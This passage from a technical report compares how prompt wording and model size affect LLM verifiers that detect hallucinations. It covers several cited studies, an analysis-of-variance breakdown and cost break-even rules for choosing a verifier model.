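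Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, found that whether claim-by-claim checking helps depends on which faults count. Four models checked answers against a reference answer in a single reply, either claim by claim or as a whole. On TruthfulQA, where the faulty answers were common misconceptions, claim-by-claim checking was 0.5 to 3.3 points more accurate, a significant difference for two of the four models. On ASQA, where the faulty answers left out half of the required content, it was 7 to 16 points less accurate, because a list of the claims in an answer does not show what is missing. Zhang also labelled 60 of the answers by hand and accepted nine of the incomplete ones as correct. With these labels, claim-by-claim checking was slightly more accurate for all three models compared. A team that does not count omissions as hallucinations can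 therefore largely disregard the ASQA result.

Rewording a prompt changed the score less than switching between claim-by-claim and whole-answer checking. On a small ASQA sample, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78% with all three versions of the claim-by-claim prompt and 88% to 94% with three versions of the whole-answer prompt. On TruthfulQA, it scored between 95% and 97.5% with the six prompts.

### Annotated examples

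Worked examples did not help GPT-4 on HaluEval, but those examples came from other documents. FaithJudge, which Tamber and colleagues introduced, shows the verifier other answers based on the same source. FaithBench has ten summaries of each article, written by different models. To judge one summary, the verifier receives the other nine, with the hallucinated passages marked by human annotators. For each marked passage, it also receives the relevant parts of the article and a label for the error.

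The researchers compared FaithJudge with the structured prompt from FACTS Grounding, a Google leaderboard, using the reasoning model o3-mini for both.

| Texts | FACTS Grounding prompt | FaithJudge | Gain in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, texts describing data | 75.1% | 85.1% | +10.0 |
| RAGTruth, answers to questions | 81.6% | 85.4% | +3.8 |
| RAGTruth, summaries | 80.3% | 84.9% | +4.6 |
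| FaithBench, summaries | 65.2% | 77.6% | +12.4 |

With more examples, the detection rate rose considerably and the false-alarm rate only slightly. On the clear-cut FaithBench summaries, FaithJudge caught 322 of 396 hallucinated ones (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 sound ones (13%). With the FACTS Grounding prompt, balanced accuracy on these summaries was 69%. If that prompt's false-alarm rate was 10%, for example, it caught 48% of the hallucinated summaries, and lowering its threshold to catch 81% would have raised the false-alarm rate to about 37%. The examples therefore probably improved the verifier's judgement.

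It remains unsettled whether true statements that are missing from the source, which FaithBench labels "benign", should count as hallucinations. FaithJudge flagged 34 of the 84 summaries in this class. Without any change in its verdicts, the detection rate falls from 81% to 74% if these summaries count as hallucinated, and the false-alarm rate rises from 13% to 21% if they count as sound.

FaithJudge suits a team that repeatedly tests new generators on the same documents. For a new document, someone would first have to annotate several answers, which would save little work unless the team then had many more to check. The team also cannot infer from the gains how much examples from other documents would help, because nine annotated summaries of an article show which of its details models tend to get wrong.

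### The form of the answer

In the tool-calling study, Verma and colleagues compared a free-form prompt with a structured one that asked for a separate score and a short justification for each of the four aspects. When Qwen3-32B judged calls written by Llama 3.3 70B and could consult the correct calls, the free-form prompt lowered agreement with the rules by 4.8 to 6.5 points. This was the largest effect of any setting they tested, but it did not generalise. When QwQ-32B judged calls written by the much smaller SmolLM3-3B, the structured prompt raised agreement by 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones, but lowered it by 0.8 on hard ones.

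The default score also mattered. When the verifiers had no correct calls to consult, the standard prompt told them to start from full marks. Starting from half marks instead improved agreement on hard requests by at most 1 point for the three strongest generators, but by 4 and 6 points for the two weakest, because a high default does more harm when more of the outputs are wrong.

Zhang found signs that the fields a model must fill in can affect its verdict even when the rest of the prompt calls for a different approach. When models received the whole-answer instructions but had to fill in fields designed for claim-by-claim checking, accuracy on ASQA fell from 88% to 80% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 72% to 62% for GPT-4.1. These differences are only suggestive, since each amounts to four or five answers in a test of 50.

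### How FACTS Grounding chose its prompts

FACTS Grounding tests whether long responses stay within a supplied document. Its first version used three models as verifiers, and Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, chose a prompt for each by comparing seven templates on 402 private responses that people had labelled:

- Response-level asks for one verdict on the whole response, after step-by-step thinking.
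- Implicit span-level asks for a label for every sentence and then a verdict, all in one reply.
- Span-level checks each part of the response in a separate request.
- JSON, named after a data format, asks for a label, a reason and a supporting excerpt for each sentence, and tells the verifier to be very strict.
- JSON (alt) is similar but lacks the instruction to be strict.
- JSON with double-check uses the JSON template, then asks whether each excerpt really supports its sentence.
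- The SimpleQA template takes its name from a test of short factual answers.

The paper treats "accurate" as the positive class, so its figures have been converted for the table. Each cell gives the detection rate, false-alarm rate and macro-F1, in that order, as percentages. Bold marks the template the researchers chose.

| Template | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
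| Response-level | 27 / 7 / 62 | 5 / 4 / 49 | 6 / 1 / 52 |
| Implicit span-level | **55 / 11 / 70** | 13 / 1 / 57 | 13 / 3 / 55 |
| Span-level | 79 / 22 / 69 | 21 / 10 / 56 | 35 / 10 / 63 |
| JSON | 66 / 35 / 56 | **44 / 5 / 71** | **68 / 17 / 70** |
| JSON (alt) | 53 / 31 / 55 | 31 / 4 / 66 | 47 / 12 / 67 |
| JSON with double-check | 74 / 49 / 50 | 63 / 21 / 65 | 82 / 39 / 58 |
| SimpleQA | 11 / 1 / 55 | 6 / 1 / 52 | 2 / 1 / 47 |

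When asked for a single verdict, the three verifiers caught at most 27% of the inaccurate responses, even with step-by-step thinking. All three caught more when they had to label every sentence first. The strict JSON template produced more detections and more false alarms than the alternative version, but detection rose more. d′ was also higher for all three models, so the extra flags were not indiscriminate. The two templates also ask for different excerpts, which may explain part of the gain.

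Double-checking caught more inaccurate responses, but the false alarm rate rose by 13 to 22 percentage points and d′ fell for every model. Balanced accuracy still rose from 69% to 71% for Gemini, because Gemini had flagged so few responses with the original template.

The researchers selected templates by macro-F1. Had they used balanced accuracy, they would have chosen the span-level template for Claude, by 78% to 72%, and the double-checking template for Gemini, but kept the JSON template for GPT-4o. The error rates imply that only about 62 of the responses were inaccurate, so each detection rate has a standard error of up to 6 points, and some of these choices could change with another sample. The selected templates' scores are also slightly inflated because they come from the same responses used to select them.

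*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second version in December 2025. This version kept the questions and documents but replaced the three verifiers with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and slightly modified the prompt. The paper compares the old and new prompts on 320 labelled responses, of which 68 were inaccurate according to the published rates. The table gives the results for four of the tested models.

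| Model | Detection rate, old → new prompt | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28% → 68% | 7% → 27% | 60% → 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% → 46% | 8% → 17% | 63% → 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15% → 18% | 1% → 7% | 57% → 55% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34% → 10% | 10% → 5% | 62% → 53% |

The small prompt change more than doubled GPT-5's detection rate and raised its balanced accuracy by 10 points, although its plain accuracy fell from 79% to 72%. Most of this came from a lower threshold for flagging responses. GPT-5's d′ rose only from about 0.9 to 1.1, and with 68 inaccurate responses, chance could explain that difference. GPT-5 had rarely flagged anything with the old prompt, so lowering the threshold alone might have produced much of the same gain. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged fewer responses with the new prompt, and its d′ fell from about 0.9 to 0.4.

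## Whether the size gap stays the same across prompts

The new FACTS Grounding prompt helped GPT-5 and hurt Gemini 2.0 Flash, changing the gap between them by 19 points. Two models from the same developer can also respond differently to a prompt. In Factored Verification, GPT-4 led ChatGPT by 14 points with step-by-step reasoning, but by only 5 when the program checked each claim separately. The team therefore can't assume that a size gap measured with one prompt will hold for others.

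### Six prompts for Llama 3 8B and 70B

Gogoulou and colleagues made the fullest comparison of two model sizes across prompts, using HalluciGen, a collection of paraphrases and translations. They ran the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B from the original Llama 3 release. These models differ in little except size, so they isolate its effect better than Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B do, but they are old, dating from 2024.

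The English paraphrase test has 119 pairs, each with one good paraphrase and one hallucinated one. Annotators made most of the hallucinations by hand, for example by changing a number or adding a negation. Because the model must choose between the two paraphrases, F1 is close to the share of correct choices, and guessing scores about 0.50.

| Prompt | What the model has to pick | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Size gap |
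|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hallucination, with a definition | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| 2 | The same, in the role of an "AI judge" | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| 3 | The hallucination, without a definition | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| 4 | The text that contradicts the source | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| 5 | The text that supports the source | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| 6 | The bad paraphrase | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
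| Average | | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.35 |

Prompt 5 reverses the task, and the researchers reversed the answers before scoring them. The smaller model scored more than twice as high as it did with Prompt 4, and the gap between the models fell from 0.51 to 0.07. That fall is almost seven standard errors if the four scores have independent errors. The remaining gap is about eight pairs, which could be chance.

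The smaller model could evidently tell a good paraphrase from a bad one, but it often failed when the instruction asked for the bad one. With Prompt 5, it scored higher than the larger model did with Prompt 1 or Prompt 3. A team that tested the 8B model with Prompt 5 and the 70B model with Prompt 3 would conclude that the smaller model leads by 18 points.

The next table extends the comparison to Swedish paraphrases (119 test items) and three translation directions (100 test items each). For some tasks, the researchers also translated the prompts.

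| Task | Prompt language | Average gap | Smallest gap | Largest gap | Gap with Prompt 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English paraphrases | English | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| Swedish paraphrases | English | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Swedish paraphrases | Swedish | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| French to English | English | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| French to English | French | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
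| English to German | English | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| German to English | English | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| German to English | German | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.03 |

The larger model scored higher in 47 of these 48 comparisons and tied in the other, but the size of its lead depended heavily on the prompt. For example, on translations from French, switching from English to French prompts lowered the smaller model's average from 0.61 to 0.50 and raised the larger one's from 0.74 to 0.80.

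Much of the larger model's average lead came from poor prompts, which lowered its scores less than the smaller model's. When each model uses its best prompt for a task, in whichever language, the gap is 0.17 on Swedish paraphrases and between 0.04 and 0.08 on the other four tasks. Picking the best of several prompts slightly inflates these scores for both models.

Because of the forced choice, a prompt could not raise a model's score by making it flag more often. The changes in the gap therefore reflect how well each model followed the instruction. For a team that checks texts one at a time, the prompt would also change how readily each model flags a text.

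A small model trained to recognise entailment, which takes no prompt, scored 0.90 on the English paraphrases and 0.92 on the Swedish ones. Llama 3 70B beat it with three of the six prompts in English and with none in Swedish.

### Why larger models sometimes scored lower

Two other families in the study seem to contradict the Llama results. Mixtral 8x22B scored below the smaller Mixtral 8x7B in 46 of the same 48 combinations of task and prompt. On English paraphrases, the larger model averaged 0.63 and the smaller one 0.81, and the gap (larger minus smaller) ranged from −0.39 to +0.03.

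Unusable answers explain part of this. Mixtral 8x22B often replied that both texts or neither text was a hallucination, which counted as an error. The researchers limited every reply to five tokens and asked the models to begin with "The answer is:", so a reply that began any other way could end before the verdict. Mixtral 8x22B's low scores are therefore weak evidence that a larger model judges worse, but a team using the same prompts and software would have had the same failures. Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 8B both did best with Prompt 5 on almost every task.

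The gap between two sizes of GPT-SW3, a family of Scandinavian models, changed sign depending on the prompt. On English paraphrases, the 20B model scored 0.44 to 0.55 with five of the prompts and 0.31 with Prompt 5. The 40B model scored 0.22 to 0.31 with the same five and 0.50 with Prompt 5. Gogoulou and colleagues report that the 20B model named the first text for nearly every pair. If the hallucination came first in about 60% of the pairs, a model that always named the first text would score about 0.45 with the five prompts and about 0.23 with Prompt 5, which reverses the answers. Always naming the second text would swap those two scores, which is close to what the 40B model scored. The change of sign probably reflects which position each model favoured, not how well it detected hallucinations.

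Gogoulou and colleagues conclude from the standard deviation of each model's six scores that performance is stable across prompts, with Mixtral 8x22B and to some extent Llama 3 8B as exceptions. On English paraphrases, Mixtral 8x7B was stable by that measure, at 0.03, and Llama 3 70B fairly stable, at 0.09. But a model that gives the same answer to everything also looks stable. EuroLLM-1.7B had a standard deviation of 0.00 on Swedish paraphrases because it scored 0.32 to 0.34 with every prompt. For someone choosing between Llama 3 8B and 70B, the 8B model's exception matters more than the general finding.

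### Splitting the variation into model, prompt and interaction

Analysis of variance puts a number on how much the gap changes. It writes each score as a sum of four parts:

score = overall average + model effect + prompt effect + interaction

The interaction is whatever the first three parts leave unexplained. If it were zero for every score, the size gap would be the same with every prompt. For the 12 Llama scores on English paraphrases, the calculation runs as follows:

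1. The overall average is 0.687. The squared distances of the 12 scores from it add up to 0.611, which is the total variation.
2. The two model averages, 0.510 and 0.863, each lie 0.177 from the overall average. Squaring this and multiplying by 12 gives 0.375 for the model.
3. The six prompt averages range from 0.520 for Prompt 3 to 0.905 for Prompt 5. Their squared distances from the overall average add up to 0.087, and multiplying by the two models gives 0.173 for the prompt.
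4. The remainder, 0.611 − 0.375 − 0.173, is 0.063 for the interaction.

The model accounts for 61% of the variation, the prompt for 28% and the interaction between them for 10%. With 119 pairs, sampling error alone would produce an interaction of roughly 0.007, so it doesn't explain most of the observed 0.063.

Some of the interaction is unavoidable, though, because scores can't exceed 1. Without any interaction, Llama 3 70B would score 0.863 + 0.218 = 1.08 with Prompt 5. A model that already does well has little room to gain from a good prompt, so good prompts tend to narrow the size gap. Log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p) for a score p, have no maximum, and on that scale the interaction's share falls to 7%.

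These shares come from the models and prompts in the analysis and may not hold for other verifiers or prompts. The table shows how they change for English paraphrases.

| Scores in the analysis | Model | Prompt | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and 70B, six prompts | 61% | 28% | 10% |
| The same scores as log-odds | 61% | 33% | 7% |
| Llama 3 8B and 70B, without Prompt 5 | 85% | 12% | 3% |
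| Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B, six prompts | 17% | 47% | 36% |

Leaving out one prompt makes the interaction between model and prompt almost disappear. Replacing the 8B model with one close in ability to the 70B model makes the choice of model look unimportant. Whether the model or the prompt appears to matter more therefore depends on which of them the researcher varies more.

A published claim has failed for this reason. The first version of *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a study of how rewording affects verdicts, concluded from three Anthropic models that the task mattered more than the choice of judge. The researchers withdrew the claim after testing 25 models from several developers and finding that these models differed far more from one another. Messing shows how much the measurement scale can matter. When three models labelled 141 responses as safe or unsafe, their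 disagreements about particular items made up 44% of the variance in the verdicts, but 87% when the same verdicts were analysed in log-odds.

### GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini with three definitions

In a newer study, Valjakka and colleagues had models judge one answer at a time. They ran their strict and factual prompts with both GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, two models of the same generation. OpenAI has not published their sizes, but mini is the higher tier and presumably the larger model. A third prompt adds more detailed rules to the factual one.

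| Prompt | Detection rate, nano → mini | False-alarm rate, nano → mini | Balanced accuracy, nano → mini | Size gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 88% → 96% | 34% → 51% | 76.5% → 72.6% | −4.0 |
| Factual | 78% → 84% | 13% → 12% | 82.3% → 86.0% | +3.7 |
| Factual, extended | 77% → 86% | 14% → 13% | 81.6% → 86.0% | +4.5 |

GPT-5 mini caught 6 to 9 percentage points more of the hallucinations than nano with every prompt. Its false-alarm rate was about the same as nano's with the two factual prompts but 17 points higher with the strict one, so overall it went from about 4 points ahead of nano to 4 points behind. The change between the first two prompts is about three standard errors if the models' errors are independent.

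The reversal comes from the threshold for flagging. The larger model, mini, only looked worse because it flagged half of the sound answers. d′, which measures how well a model tells the texts apart, was about 1.8 for mini and 1.6 for nano with the strict prompt, and about 2.2 and 1.9 with the factual prompt. Mini was thus at least as good as nano at telling the texts apart with every prompt, although chance could explain the small difference with the strict one.

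Many of those flags followed the strict prompt's instruction to reject details missing from the reference answer. When Valjakka and colleagues removed such details from a set of answers, the false-alarm rate with the strict prompt fell from 53% to 23%. The annotators labelled the answers by the factual definition, so a verifier that applies the strict definition more thoroughly gets a lower score. Which model scores higher here therefore depends partly on the annotators' choice of definition. If they had chosen the strict one, mini might have led with the strict prompt.

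The gap also depended on which model generated the answers. With the strict prompt, nano and mini tied on answers from Llama 3 8B, but mini trailed nano by almost 10 points on those from Mistral 7B, which were longer and left more room for extra details. With the factual prompt, mini led by 1 to 5 points on all three generators' answers.

Across all seven models, the benefit of switching from the strict to the factual prompt did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Balanced accuracy rose by 25 points for GPT-5.4, which moved from last place to second. It rose by 13 points for GPT-5 mini, 9 for Qwen2.5 7B, 6 for GPT-5 nano and 4 for Gemma 2 9B, and barely changed for Claude Opus 4.7 and Llama 3 8B. Claude Opus 4.7 had flagged only 17% of the sound answers with the strict prompt. Llama 3 8B stopped raising false alarms with the factual prompt, but its detection rate also fell, from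 73% to 35%.

### Current models with a reference answer

Prompts may matter less when strong models do an easier task. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten recent models with every combination of three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. The models judged 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro to very hard exam questions, and they received the verified correct answer each time. The shortest prompt was a minimal instruction, while the longest had detailed criteria, a reasoning procedure and examples.

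Accuracy averaged 96.5% across the 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort, and the worst combination reached 92.7%. Changing only the model changed accuracy by 1.2 points on average, changing only the prompt by 0.4, and changing only the reasoning effort by 0.1. With differences this small, the gap between larger and smaller models can't vary much across prompts. However, the study has no clean comparison of two sizes from the same model family. The correct labels also came mostly from the models' own verdicts. When at least 90% of the combinations agreed on an answer, the study counted that answer as correct. This makes the models look more accurate and more alike than they may be.

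The kind of error still changed a good deal with the prompt. Misses, or wrong answers that the model accepted, made up 81% of errors with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest. Nine of the ten models became stricter in this way. On the 124 answers where nearly all the combinations agreed, every error by GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra was a false alarm, while every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a miss. A stricter prompt would therefore worsen the imbalance between false alarms and misses for the two OpenAI models but could help Gemini 3.7 Flash.

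### Whether two sizes of one family respond alike

A prompt that helps a small model might also help a larger model from the same family. The largest test of this is *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026), a study of automated scoring in 27 languages. It tested four open models (Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen2.5 72B, Gemma 3 27B and Aya Expanse 32B) with nine kinds of prompt, such as a plain instruction, scored examples, step-by-step reasoning, an expert role, or instructions in the language of the text. The models scored translations, summaries, answers and mathematical solutions from 1 to 5, more than a million times in all.

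The researchers report eta squared, the share of the variation in all the scores that each influence accounts for:

| Influence | All tasks | Summaries | Question answering | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.087 | 0.438 | 0.251 | 0.222 |
| Prompting strategy | 0.012 | 0.057 | 0.059 | 0.036 |
| Interaction of the two | 0.056 | 0.165 | 0.247 | 0.297 |

These shares are much smaller than those for the 12 average scores from HalluciGen because the total here includes differences between individual texts. Of the variation that the three influences explain across all tasks, the judge accounts for 56%, the strategy for 8% and their interaction for 36%. This suggests that the best prompt depends on the model.

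The unusual combination of Gemma and the plain instruction contributes to the interaction, much as Prompt 5 did in HalluciGen. With that instruction, Gemma gave answers an average of only 2.3 out of 5, but with other prompts its scores were similar to the other models'. Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised Gemma's scores by 0.83 and lowered Aya's by 0.32. Part of Gemma's rise must be a recovery from its low starting point.

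Across strategies, the average scores of the two Qwen models varied much more similarly than those of models from different families. The two Qwen models' scores had a correlation of 0.82, while Aya's correlation with each of them was about 0.4 and Gemma's correlations with the other three models were between −0.17 and 0.03. This suggests that the gap between two sizes of one family changes less from prompt to prompt than the gap between two families. But the larger Qwen model is only a little over twice the size of the smaller one. Llama 3 70B is almost nine times the size of Llama 3 8B, and their scores with the six English prompts in HalluciGen have a lower correlation, 0.61, though six prompts give only a rough estimate.

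Most of the texts in the multilingual study were also human-written references, which should all get high scores. The results therefore show how a prompt shifts a model's scores on good texts, which resembles a change in false alarms, but not whether the prompt helps the model find errors.

Mehrabi and colleagues could compare the scores with human ratings for about 12,500 machine translations into or from African languages. The table shows the correlation for four strategies.

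| Strategy | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert role | 0.415 | 0.366 | −0.049 |
| English instructions with a note on the language | 0.398 | 0.335 | −0.063 |
| Instructions in the language of the text | 0.414 | 0.356 | −0.058 |
| Translation into English first | 0.266 | 0.250 | −0.016 |

The larger model's ratings agreed slightly less with human ratings than the smaller model's did with every prompt, and the gap changed little. The researchers quantized the 72B model but apparently ran the 32B model at full precision, which may have reduced the larger model's accuracy. The ratings also measure overall translation quality, and added or contradictory content is only one part of that.

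### Whether larger verifiers are steadier when the wording changes

Testing larger models with a single prompt would be less risky if they gave the same verdict however the question was phrased. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how much verdicts changed with wording, using 880 items from four tasks. For the factuality task, each model judged 250 statements without a source. One pair of wordings was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", each followed by a request for a yes or no answer.

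A model may also change its verdict when it receives the identical prompt again. The researchers therefore sent each prompt twice and subtracted one rate of agreement from the other:

cost of rewording = agreement between two wordings − agreement between two identical prompts

The table gives their results on factuality for three sizes of Qwen3.

| Model | Same verdict with new wording | Same verdict with identical prompt | Cost of rewording (points) |
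|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 85.2% | 91.2% | −6.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 88.8% | 93.0% | −4.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.2% | 99.6% | −4.4 |

Larger models did not consistently lose fewer points when the prompt was reworded. On a task where models chose the more relevant of two passages, the loss was 3.2 points for the 8B model, 0.4 for the 14B and 3.6 for the 32B. Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that size did not predict stability within this family. The intervals around the three factuality results overlap almost completely, so the test could not have detected a small trend.

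The first column may matter more to a buyer than the last, because a team that rewords its prompt and runs the texts again will see every changed verdict, whatever caused it. On factuality, 15% of verdicts changed for the smallest model and 5% for the largest. Agreement between wordings also rose with size on the other three tasks. The larger Qwen3 models were steadier overall, mainly because their verdicts changed less often when the same prompt was repeated.

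In the same study, the larger Llama model did lose fewer points than the smaller one on all four tasks when the prompt was reworded. On factuality, Llama 3 8B lost 11.4 points and Llama 3.3 70B lost 4.8. These two models again differ in version as well as size.

A model that makes the same mistakes with both wordings counts as perfectly stable, so stable verdicts can still be wrong. A model can also change many verdicts and keep the same balanced accuracy if the changes cancel out.

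### Whether longer prompts favour larger models

The best prompt for a small model may be simpler than the best one for a large model. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) started with 37 general models and five prompts, then tested the 12 best models with three prompts on all 534 labelled items. The first prompt gave a basic instruction, the second added detailed criteria, and the third also guided the model's reasoning step by step.

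Models with 32 billion parameters or more scored highest with the more complex prompts, especially the step-by-step one. Most smaller open models did better with the basic instruction or the detailed criteria, and so did GPT-4o mini. Qwen2.5 14B was an exception and did best with the step-by-step prompt. Testing both sizes with one elaborate prompt would therefore tend to overstate the size gap.

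Most of the items concern harmful or illegal content, and only 68 test whether an answer is true, with a reference supplied. One annotator labelled every item. Length may also have affected the format of the answers rather than the models' judgement. On the 34 items about attempts to bypass a model's safety rules, models of up to 32 billion parameters commonly gave unreadable answers to 15% to 26% of the step-by-step requests.

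HalluciGen offers some support for the same pattern. Its Prompt 2 differs from Prompt 1 mainly by adding a sentence that gives the model the role of an AI judge. Across the eight combinations of task and prompt language, Prompt 2 raised Llama 3 70B's score by about 0.13 on average and Llama 3 8B's by about 0.03. The evidence from the newer GPT-5 models is much weaker. The extended factual prompt changed the balanced accuracy of both nano and mini by less than 1 point. Mini's lead grew from 3.7 to 4.5 points, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

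## Deciding whether the larger model is worth its price

Whether a better verifier is worth buying depends on how the team uses its verdicts. The team may use them to stop bad texts before anyone relies on them, to estimate how often its generator hallucinates, or to rank several generators. Errors do the most harm in the first use, because each one blocks a good text or lets a bad one through.

### The break-even rule

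Suppose that a person reads every flagged text and the rest go out unread. Write p for the prevalence, M for the cost of a miss and A for the cost of a false alarm. The average cost of handling one text is then

price of the check + p × (1 − detection rate) × M + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate × A

The larger model pays for itself if this total is lower than the smaller model's. Subtracting one total from the other gives the rule:

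extra price per check < p × (gain in detection rate) × M − (1 − p) × (rise in false-alarm rate) × A

If the larger model raises fewer false alarms, the rise is negative and the last term counts in its favour. Each model should run with the prompt the team would use for it in practice, since the performance gap between the models changes with the prompt.

M is the harm from a hallucination that the verifier misses, minus the cost of handling one it catches, because someone still has to read and correct the text. A is mostly the cost of the reader's time. The annotators who rechecked claims for Seo and colleagues took four minutes per claim, which costs $2 at $30 an hour.

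Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, also put a price on delay. On source checks, GPT-6 Luna took about 0.26 seconds per text and GPT-6 Sol took 2 seconds. The extra time adds to Sol's cost if a user is waiting for the answer, but not if the checks run overnight.

### What GPT-6 Sol's extra price buys

In October 2026, Sol cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and Luna cost $0.10 per million input tokens. Based on the bills Liu and colleagues recorded, checking a million texts against their sources would cost about $4,100 with Sol and $164 with Luna. Checking them for fabrications would cost less, about $2,170 with Sol and $62 with Luna, because those requests contained no source. Sol's bill was 25 to 35 times Luna's, although its input price is 20 times as high, because Sol's bill also included the verdicts it wrote out. OpenAI charges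 the same token prices for the newer GPT-6.2 Sol.

The table applies the two models' error rates to 1,000 texts, 50 of which contain the error (5% prevalence). The last two columns give the change from Luna to Sol.

| Kind of error (collection) | Luna: detection, false alarms | Sol: detection, false alarms | Extra price of Sol | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with a source (RAGTruth) | 98%, 70% | 94%, 29% | $3.94 | −2 | −390 |
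| Fabrications (HADTest) | 91%, 19% | 92%, 7% | $2.10 | +0.5 | −114 |
| Fabrications (FAVABench) | 85%, 48% | 59%, 22% | $2.10 | −13 | −247 |
| Self-contradictions (ContraDoc) | 44%, 8% | 69%, 13% | $2.64 | +12.5 | +48 |

On source checks, Sol catches slightly fewer hallucinations than Luna but raises 390 fewer false alarms. At $2 each, those false alarms would have cost $780, while Sol costs $3.94 more than Luna. Luna is the better choice only if a false alarm costs less than about 1 cent, or if a miss costs roughly 200 times as much as a false alarm. At these error rates, Luna would flag 71% of the texts, so it would save the reader little work.

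The two rows on fabrications lead to different decisions, even though the models' pooled scores were almost equal. On HADTest, Sol is worth its price once a false alarm costs about 2 cents. On FAVABench, Sol misses 13 more fabrications but avoids 247 false alarms, so it is better only if a miss costs less than about 19 times as much as a false alarm. A team concerned mainly with misses would get a worse result from Sol at 35 times the price.

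Zellinger and Thomson found a similarly low threshold on difficult mathematics questions, where models that reason before answering offered a better trade-off than non-reasoning models once a mistake cost more than 1 cent. They advise teams that automate meaningful work to use the most powerful model available, since errors probably cost far more than the model. The prices above support that cost comparison. But the advice holds only if the more powerful model makes fewer of the errors that matter, and Sol does not do so on FAVABench.

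The team should also try moving the cheaper model's cut-off before applying the rule. If the scores on RAGTruth followed the bell curves of signal detection theory, a stricter cut-off that lowered Luna's false-alarm rate to Sol's 29% would leave its detection rate at about 83%. Sol would then catch about five more hallucinations per 1,000 texts, for roughly 75 cents each. That is still cheap for most purposes, but it is a much smaller advantage than avoiding 390 false alarms.

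### Why balanced accuracy cannot settle the choice

Perplexity's decision model pplx and GPT-6 Sol both have a balanced accuracy of about 82.7% on RAGTruth, and pplx costs only $34 per million texts. But pplx misses 31.5% of the hallucinated texts and wrongly flags 3.2% of the sound ones, while Sol misses 5.9% and wrongly flags 28.8%. Sol's detection rate and false-alarm rate are therefore both 25.6 points higher.

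At a prevalence of 5%, 1,000 texts include 50 hallucinated and 950 sound ones. Sol catches about 13 more hallucinations than pplx (25.6% of 50) and raises about 243 more false alarms (25.6% of 950). Leaving price aside, Sol is the better choice only if missing a hallucination is more than 19 times as harmful as a false alarm (243 / 12.8).

If two verifiers have the same balanced accuracy, the difference in their detection rates equals the difference in their false-alarm rates. These differences cancel out of the rule, so the break-even ratio of M to A is (1 − p) / p.

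| Prevalence | Extra hallucinations Sol catches per 1,000 texts | Extra false alarms | A miss must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 253 | 99 false alarms |
| 5% | 13 | 243 | 19 false alarms |
| 20% | 51 | 205 | 4 false alarms |
| 50% | 128 | 128 | 1 false alarm |

Balanced accuracy therefore ranks verifiers by the total cost of their errors only if the ratio of the two costs matches the prevalence in this way. A newspaper that checks mostly sound summaries and can dismiss a false alarm in a minute might prefer Sol. A team that cannot read an extra quarter of its texts would prefer pplx.

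The price of the model barely affects this choice when people read the flagged texts. If a false alarm costs $2, Sol beats pplx when a miss costs more than $38.00, or $38.30 once the price of the checks is included. The price matters more if a false alarm costs only 1 cent, because including it raises the threshold from 19 cents to 51 cents.

The two models also miss different texts. Pplx caught 57% of the RAGTruth responses with one marked error and 96% of those with three or more, while Sol caught 91% and 99%. Of the responses whose errors were all subtle, pplx caught 42% and Sol 78%. Which model does better also depends on the generator, the model that wrote the text. On texts from Llama 2, pplx had a balanced accuracy of 85% and Sol 78%, but on texts from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, pplx fell to 54%, close to guessing, while Sol scored 80%. The tie in the two models' average scores is therefore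 a poor guide for a team with a capable generator.

### Paying for a longer prompt instead

The same rule applies to a change of prompt, where the extra price is the cost of the additional tokens. Some changes are almost free, such as the new FACTS Grounding prompt, which raised GPT-5's detection rate by 40 percentage points and its false-alarm rate by 20. At a prevalence of 5%, the new prompt is better if a miss costs more than 9.5 times as much as a false alarm.

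Other changes add many tokens. The next table shows the cost of checking a million texts, assuming a 1,300-token source, a 200-token text and a 200-token instruction for each check. It uses OpenAI's list prices per million tokens. Luna costs $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, and Sol costs $2 and $10.

| Prompt | Input tokens per text | Output tokens per text | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
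| Verdict only | 1,700 | 10 | $175 | $3,500 |
| 500 tokens of reasoning first | 1,700 | 510 | $425 | $8,500 |
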